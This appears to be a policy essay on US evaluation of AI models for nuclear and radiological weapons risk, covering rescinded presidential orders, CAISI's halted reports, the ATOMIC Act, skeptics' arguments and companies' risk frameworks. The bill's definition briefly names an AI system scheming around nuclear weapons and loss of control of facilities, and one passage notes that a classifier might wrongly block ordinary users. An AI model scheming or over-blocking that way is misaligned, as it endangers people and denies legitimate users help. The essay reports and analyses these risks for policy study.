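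The administration may also have moved the nuclear orders out of public view. Section 3(d) of NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. An order to test AI models for nuclear risks would fit in such an annex, and nobody without access can rule that out. But Biden published his nuclear orders in considerable detail, so the subject's sensitivity alone would not have required Trump to classify a replacement.

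The rescission removed DOE's duty under NSM-25 to test models, but it did not forbid testing. NSPM-11 does not change the powers agencies have by law, and NNSA's responsibilities for proliferation and nuclear terrorism do not depend on NSM-25. The 2024 agreement between DOE and Commerce may also have survived. They signed it before Biden issued NSM-25, so it is hard to describe as guidance "associated" with that memorandum, but it is not legally binding. NNSA can continue testing if it has money, staff and willing companies, but no known presidential order now requires it to finish a test by a certain date or report the results to the president.

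"Associated guidance" presumably also covers Biden's separate framework for the government's use of AI, including its rule that humans must remain involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and stressed the military chain of command, but the public text does not repeat that rule. Other policies may still require human involvement.

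### CAISI stops publishing

The government also became less open about testing in general. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced that he had written to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

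The pause seems to have continued into the fall. An Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

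The direct loss of information about nuclear risk is probably small, because DOE led the nuclear evaluations and their most important results were secret. The indirect loss may be larger, because CAISI's reports let outsiders see how government testers worked and judged a model, and DOE has published nothing comparable about its own evaluations.

### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Maloy and Jacobs introduced the ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) on 27 July 2026, seven weeks after the rescission. The bill would restore a duty to test. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating AI risks to highly classified information such as nuclear secrets. The bill would make this work a formal program at DOE's national laboratories.

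The bill would apply to the largest developers, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as companies that have spent $2 billion or more on AI development in the past five years. Deseret News reports that a developer could also qualify through the computation used to train its models, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as likely to be covered. The newspaper gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the correct figure is probably 10^26 operations in total, as in Executive Order 14110. The spending test would help to catch companies that train capable models with less computation.

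The bill also defines an "AI nuclear incident". As Deseret News summarizes it, the term covers:

- producing information or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- producing Restricted Data;
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- unauthorized access to such a system, or interference with it, by a foreign adversary or terrorist organization;
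- scheming by an AI system in connection with nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

This definition separates practical help with a weapon from the disclosure of secrets. It is also broader than NSM-25's testing orders because it includes threats to existing nuclear facilities. Jacobs made this clear by citing Three Mile Island, site of a 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. The summary does not mention radiological weapons, so whether the definition covers help with a dirty bomb made from a hospital's radioactive source may depend on what the bill counts as "nuclear material".

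Covered developers would give DOE secure access to their systems and the technical information needed to evaluate them. The program would also develop containment protocols, ways to reduce the risks, and technical standards. The bill would require DOE to send Congress a first report within a year, then yearly updates during the program's seven-year life. Biden's NSM-25 required DOE to send its yearly assessment only to the White House. The sponsors' announcement gives no budget for the program and mentions no penalties for companies that refuse.

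Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the program would gather research and would not itself put guardrails on AI. He also defended the focus on large companies, arguing that smaller developers often train on the answers of larger models, so testing the biggest models would in effect test many of the others. This argument is only partly convincing, because a smaller model might learn dangerous knowledge from a larger one without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and its developer could then add specialist training that DOE never saw.

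Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It would require DOE to set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program", according to FYI's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The House bill's program has the same name with the word "Nuclear" added. The senators' concerns went beyond weapons to include civil liberties, jobs and the loss of human control over AI, according to Congress Docket's summary. The bill's text on congress.wiki would require developers to take part and includes a section on enforcement and penalties.

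The narrower House bill might be easier to pass, since lawmakers who oppose general regulation of AI may still accept tests for nuclear risks. It went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee, and FYI's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action since its introduction. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would then have to reintroduce them.

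## Is the concern prudent or overstated?

The ATOMIC Act and NNSA's testing both rest on the assumption that an AI model could remove an obstacle to someone getting a nuclear or radiological weapon. Critics doubt this because a chatbot cannot supply plutonium and public training data should not contain the most important secrets. They also argue that nobody outside the government can check the tests, and that biological and cyber risks look more urgent.

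### Material or knowledge?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, points to "significant physical barriers to success", including access to fissile material and specialized equipment.

The Nth Country Experiment offers some support for the concern. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory began the experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next, in the spring of 1964. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, a handful of young physicists had to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. They produced a design within three years, and the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) recounts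 that press articles based on interviews with the participants went further, reporting that the device would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Nobody built the weapon the physicists designed, and they did not have to produce any plutonium or uranium. If a few newly qualified scientists could do the design work with a 1960s library, a model that does the same work is little help to a government that already employs physicists, though it might help a group that has none much more. The experiment did not test that case, because its participants had doctorates, salaries and years to spend on the problem.

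*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, accepts that material and physics impose "hard stops" however good the design software becomes, but warns that AI could make weapons programs harder to detect. A state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that are hard to spot, so inspectors concentrate on the larger plants that make the material. AI that helped a state run a less conspicuous plant, or make parts that export controls stop it from buying, would weaken the obstacle that reassures skeptics. Inspectors have missed such work before, largely overlooking Iraq's secret program until 1991.

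Allison and Herzog illustrate the danger with a mathematical model of a race between concealment and detection. They give each side a score, starting at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. The gap between the scores determines *d*, the chance that the world discovers a secret program. The expected number of undiscovered programs over ten years is then

*R* = ∫₀¹⁰ *λ*(*t*) [1 − *d*(*t*)] d*t*

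where *λ* is the yearly rate at which states start such programs. It begins at 0.05, which assumes ten capable states that each have a 0.5 percent chance of trying in a given year, and it can rise fourfold if concealment pulls far ahead. The chance of at least one undiscovered program is 1 − *e*^(−*R*).

| Scenario | Concealment technology doubles every | Chance with ordinary progress in detection | Chance with heavy early investment in detection |
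|---|---|---|---|
| AI levels off | 36 months | 16% | under 1% |
| AI improves steadily | 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| AI improves explosively | 7 months | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog stress that the model is a way to structure thinking, not a forecast. The percentages depend heavily on assumptions that skeptics would reject. The seven-month doubling time comes from general progress in AI, and no measurement shows that hiding an enrichment plant gets easier at that pace. They also cap the concealment score at 120, about twice what detection reaches with ordinary progress. This cap is so high that concealment overtakes detection after about six years even if AI levels off. The material limits they accept in principle therefore do little to limit the results. The model covers only states, so it does not estimate the risk from terrorists.

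Allison and Herzog address another objection, which they attribute to a 2025 work by Montgomery, that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programs. Complex equipment, weak institutions and a lack of hands-on skill slowed earlier programs. They reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who use it well, just as Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force. This answers the part of the objection about learning to use AI, but it is less convincing about running a reprocessing plant, where the difficulty is in the machinery and the staff.

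Skeptics have a stronger case about a model that only answers questions than about an AI agent, which can carry out a long series of tasks for its user. An agent could plan purchases, compare suppliers or troubleshoot a failing process, none of which requires secret weapons information. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it mainly studies whether a model can help someone through long, error-prone projects, because single answers are a poor guide to the danger. Governments can use AI too, and intelligence agencies already search trade, shipping and financial records for signs of illicit buying.

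The argument that weapons material is hard to get is much weaker for radiological weapons, since hospitals and industry hold suitable radioactive sources. But a dirty bomb is a simple idea, so a model may add little to what a determined attacker can already learn. Any uplift would more likely come from help obtaining a source or avoiding detection than from help with physics.

### Does a model need secrets to be dangerous?

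Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, criticized Anthropic's nuclear classifier when WIRED covered it in October 2025. She argued that a model's capabilities depend on its training data, and that if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, a filter against revealing them protects very little. A reassuring test result would be equally uninformative, since it might show only that the model lacked the data.

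Khlaaf takes other links between AI and nuclear risk seriously. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines the risks generative AI poses to nuclear safety, security and nonproliferation, including through its use in licensing nuclear facilities. Her narrower objection to the classifier concerns what a commercial chatbot could reveal.

The Nth Country Experiment is evidence against this objection, because its physicists also had no secret data and still reached a design that the laboratory considered credible. The experiment does support skeptics who think the main obstacle is material rather than secrecy.

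Some skeptics also say that a language model cannot go beyond the science it was trained on. Allison and Herzog thought this view was already weakening in 2025, because models had begun to produce original proofs and algorithms. They added that a model can become useful to a weapon-maker without being trained on weapons. Customers pay for models that are good at mathematics, coding and engineering in general, and much of a weapons program consists of such work.

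Part of Khlaaf's argument still holds. A person without the secret answers can check a model's advice no better than a company's uncleared testers can. A state with laboratories could test the model's suggestions by experiment, which a small group mostly could not do. A model's lack of secret training data should therefore limit amateurs more than governments, even though Executive Order 14110 defined the CBRN danger in terms of amateurs.

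The classifier could also alert Anthropic to someone who wants a weapon, even if Claude has no secret information and its answers are useless to that person. But Exchange Monitor reported that Anthropic was working on a way to block conversations of concern. A false alarm could then keep an ordinary user, such as a reactor engineer or a student, from getting an answer.

Khlaaf also told WIRED that such partnerships could give lightly regulated private companies access to very sensitive national security information. Anthropic's system card addresses the most direct form of this concern, stating that NNSA keeps the detailed results and gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". Cleared staff can also run a model on a government server without showing its developer what they typed.

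Commercial influence may be the more realistic concern. Axios reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had spent over a year working with NNSA on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The agency that judges Claude's nuclear risk was also helping to prepare it for secret government work, a valuable market. Anthropic has called the partnership a model that others could copy in other areas of national security. This gives both sides a reason to want the relationship to go well, though it doesn't show that NNSA assessed Claude leniently.

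### Can anyone check the tests?

Outsiders cannot check NNSA's findings, and Anthropic can barely do so, because it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and NNSA both chooses the questions and grades the answers. If NNSA's testers were poor at drawing out a model's full capabilities, they would underestimate the danger, and few people could notice.

Critics have found the same weakness in the cyber testing under Executive Order 14409, where the director of the NSA helps set the secret threshold and also applies it. Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this concentrates authority "with no outside validation", so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors, while government agencies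 would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

This remedy would be harder to apply to testing AI models for nuclear risks. The nuclear weapons laboratories are themselves federally funded research centers, but they work for NNSA. An independent assessor would need people who understand weapon design, have the necessary clearances and don't answer to NNSA. Few people outside the laboratories and their retired staff have both the knowledge and the clearances.

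Khlaaf has made a similar complaint about Anthropic's claims for its cybersecurity work. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she noted that the company gave no comparison with existing tools and no false-positive rates, and that withholding the model kept experts from validating its claims. Another commentator, Ajder, disagreed that this was "security theatre" and considered the claims substantial. Anthropic did publish a false-alarm rate for its nuclear classifier, but outsiders cannot rerun the test without the prompts.

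Defenders of secrecy can reply that test results alone may help a weapon-maker. If DOE published the questions that a model answered correctly, it would confirm that the model's answers were right. Naming a model that performed worryingly well would show a weapon-maker which one to try.

DOE has long applied this reasoning to paper documents. It released part of the Nth Country Experiment's summary report in 1995, nearly three decades after the work ended and only after a Freedom of Information Act request. According to the National Security Archive, reviewers removed specific conclusions about whether the design was practical. They also withheld the whole list of publications that the physicists had read, all of them unclassified, which would have shown the next designer which public sources were enough.

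NNSA has a good reason to keep its test questions, answers and detailed scores secret, but a much weaker one for withholding how many models it has tested, when it tested them or whether the testers compared people with and without a model. A weapon-maker would learn almost nothing from these facts, while outsiders could use them to judge whether the program is serious.

### How do AI companies rank the risk?

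AI companies appear to give nuclear weapons lower priority than biological ones in their own safety rules. They set these priorities by judging how likely and how severe a harm is and what they can measure, so a low priority does not necessarily mean that a company considers the risk small.

| Company | Nuclear and radiological | Biological and chemical | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research topic outside the main tracked categories | A tracked category, with biology first | A tracked category |
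| Anthropic | Absent from its main voluntary policy since February 2026 | Thresholds with required safeguards | Also absent from that policy, and never a formal category in it |
| Google | Part of a single CBRN category | Part of the same category | A separate category |

OpenAI gave nuclear risk more prominence in its first, beta framework, where it tracked nuclear and radiological threats together with chemical and biological ones. In a 2025 revision, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it moved them to "Research Categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI was still working on threat models when it wrote the later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three tiers of CBRN risk. The examples in the upper two tiers all concern biology or chemistry.

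OpenAI says it puts biology first because biological threats could be more severe. It says it gives nuclear and radiological threats less attention because of the physical barriers and the secrecy of the subject. Both reasons concern nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI gives radiological weapons the same low priority. Under the framework, a single incident is a systemic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A dirty bomb might kill few people, but contaminating a city center could plausibly cause that much damage.

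In September 2023, Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). It rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the new version dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, and suggests that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

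This is possible, but the same rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, which few people in 2026 would call a minor risk. Anthropic may instead have dropped nuclear thresholds because it cannot measure them itself and relies on NNSA to do so. The change is also surprising given Anthropic's earlier warnings. Zhang and Henderson quote an October 2024 passage in which Anthropic recalled predicting, about a year earlier, that models might pose real cyber and CBRN risks within two to three years. Anthropic said it was now "substantially closer" to those risks.

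Anthropic still covers radiological and nuclear threats in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law. The framework is weak evidence of the company's priorities, however, because lawmakers decide much of what it covers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists CBRN as one area of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes looking for cases in which the model could give attackers "meaningful uplift" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. Under this approach, a nuclear scenario can rank low because an attack is unlikely, even though a successful one would be catastrophic.

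Testing AI models for nuclear risks draws on largely different resources from biology or cybersecurity work, which weakens the priorities argument. Weapon physicists cannot easily switch to evaluating viruses, and Congress has restricted NNSA's AI money to its nuclear security missions. Even if biology deserves most of an AI company's attention, that does not make NNSA's work wasteful.

### Has anyone measured nuclear uplift?

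No public study appears to have measured nuclear uplift by comparing people with an AI model to a control group without one. Biology has several trials of this kind. In one, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed plans for new biological procedures, which experts then graded. The group with Claude performed about twice as well, but the experts did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

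The doubled score in the trial was substantial uplift, but it did not produce a plan that experts trusted. A nuclear test that recorded only the model's answers could not show whether the model provided a large improvement from a very low starting point or a small one that completed a workable plan.

The baseline for measuring uplift is open to dispute. OpenAI defines serious biological or chemical uplift by comparison with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023, the year it first published its policy. Because both dates are fixed, a new model can appear to give large uplift even if a rival's model or a free download already offers the same help. A fixed baseline is useful for tracking how far AI as a whole has changed the danger, but it can exaggerate what any one release adds.

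*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) examines whether access to a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan a CBRN attack compared with public tools alone. This is the right comparison for amateurs, but how much a better plan helps depends on the weapon. Someone planning a nuclear weapon would still need the fissile material, while someone planning a radiological attack might be much closer to carrying it out.

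The Livermore team of the 1960s is still the closest thing to a control group for studying AI help with nuclear weapons, because it showed what trained physicists could do with public sources and no AI. Even this work had to be done in secret. The physicists needed security clearances and had to work inside the laboratory's fence, since anything they designed would be Restricted Data.
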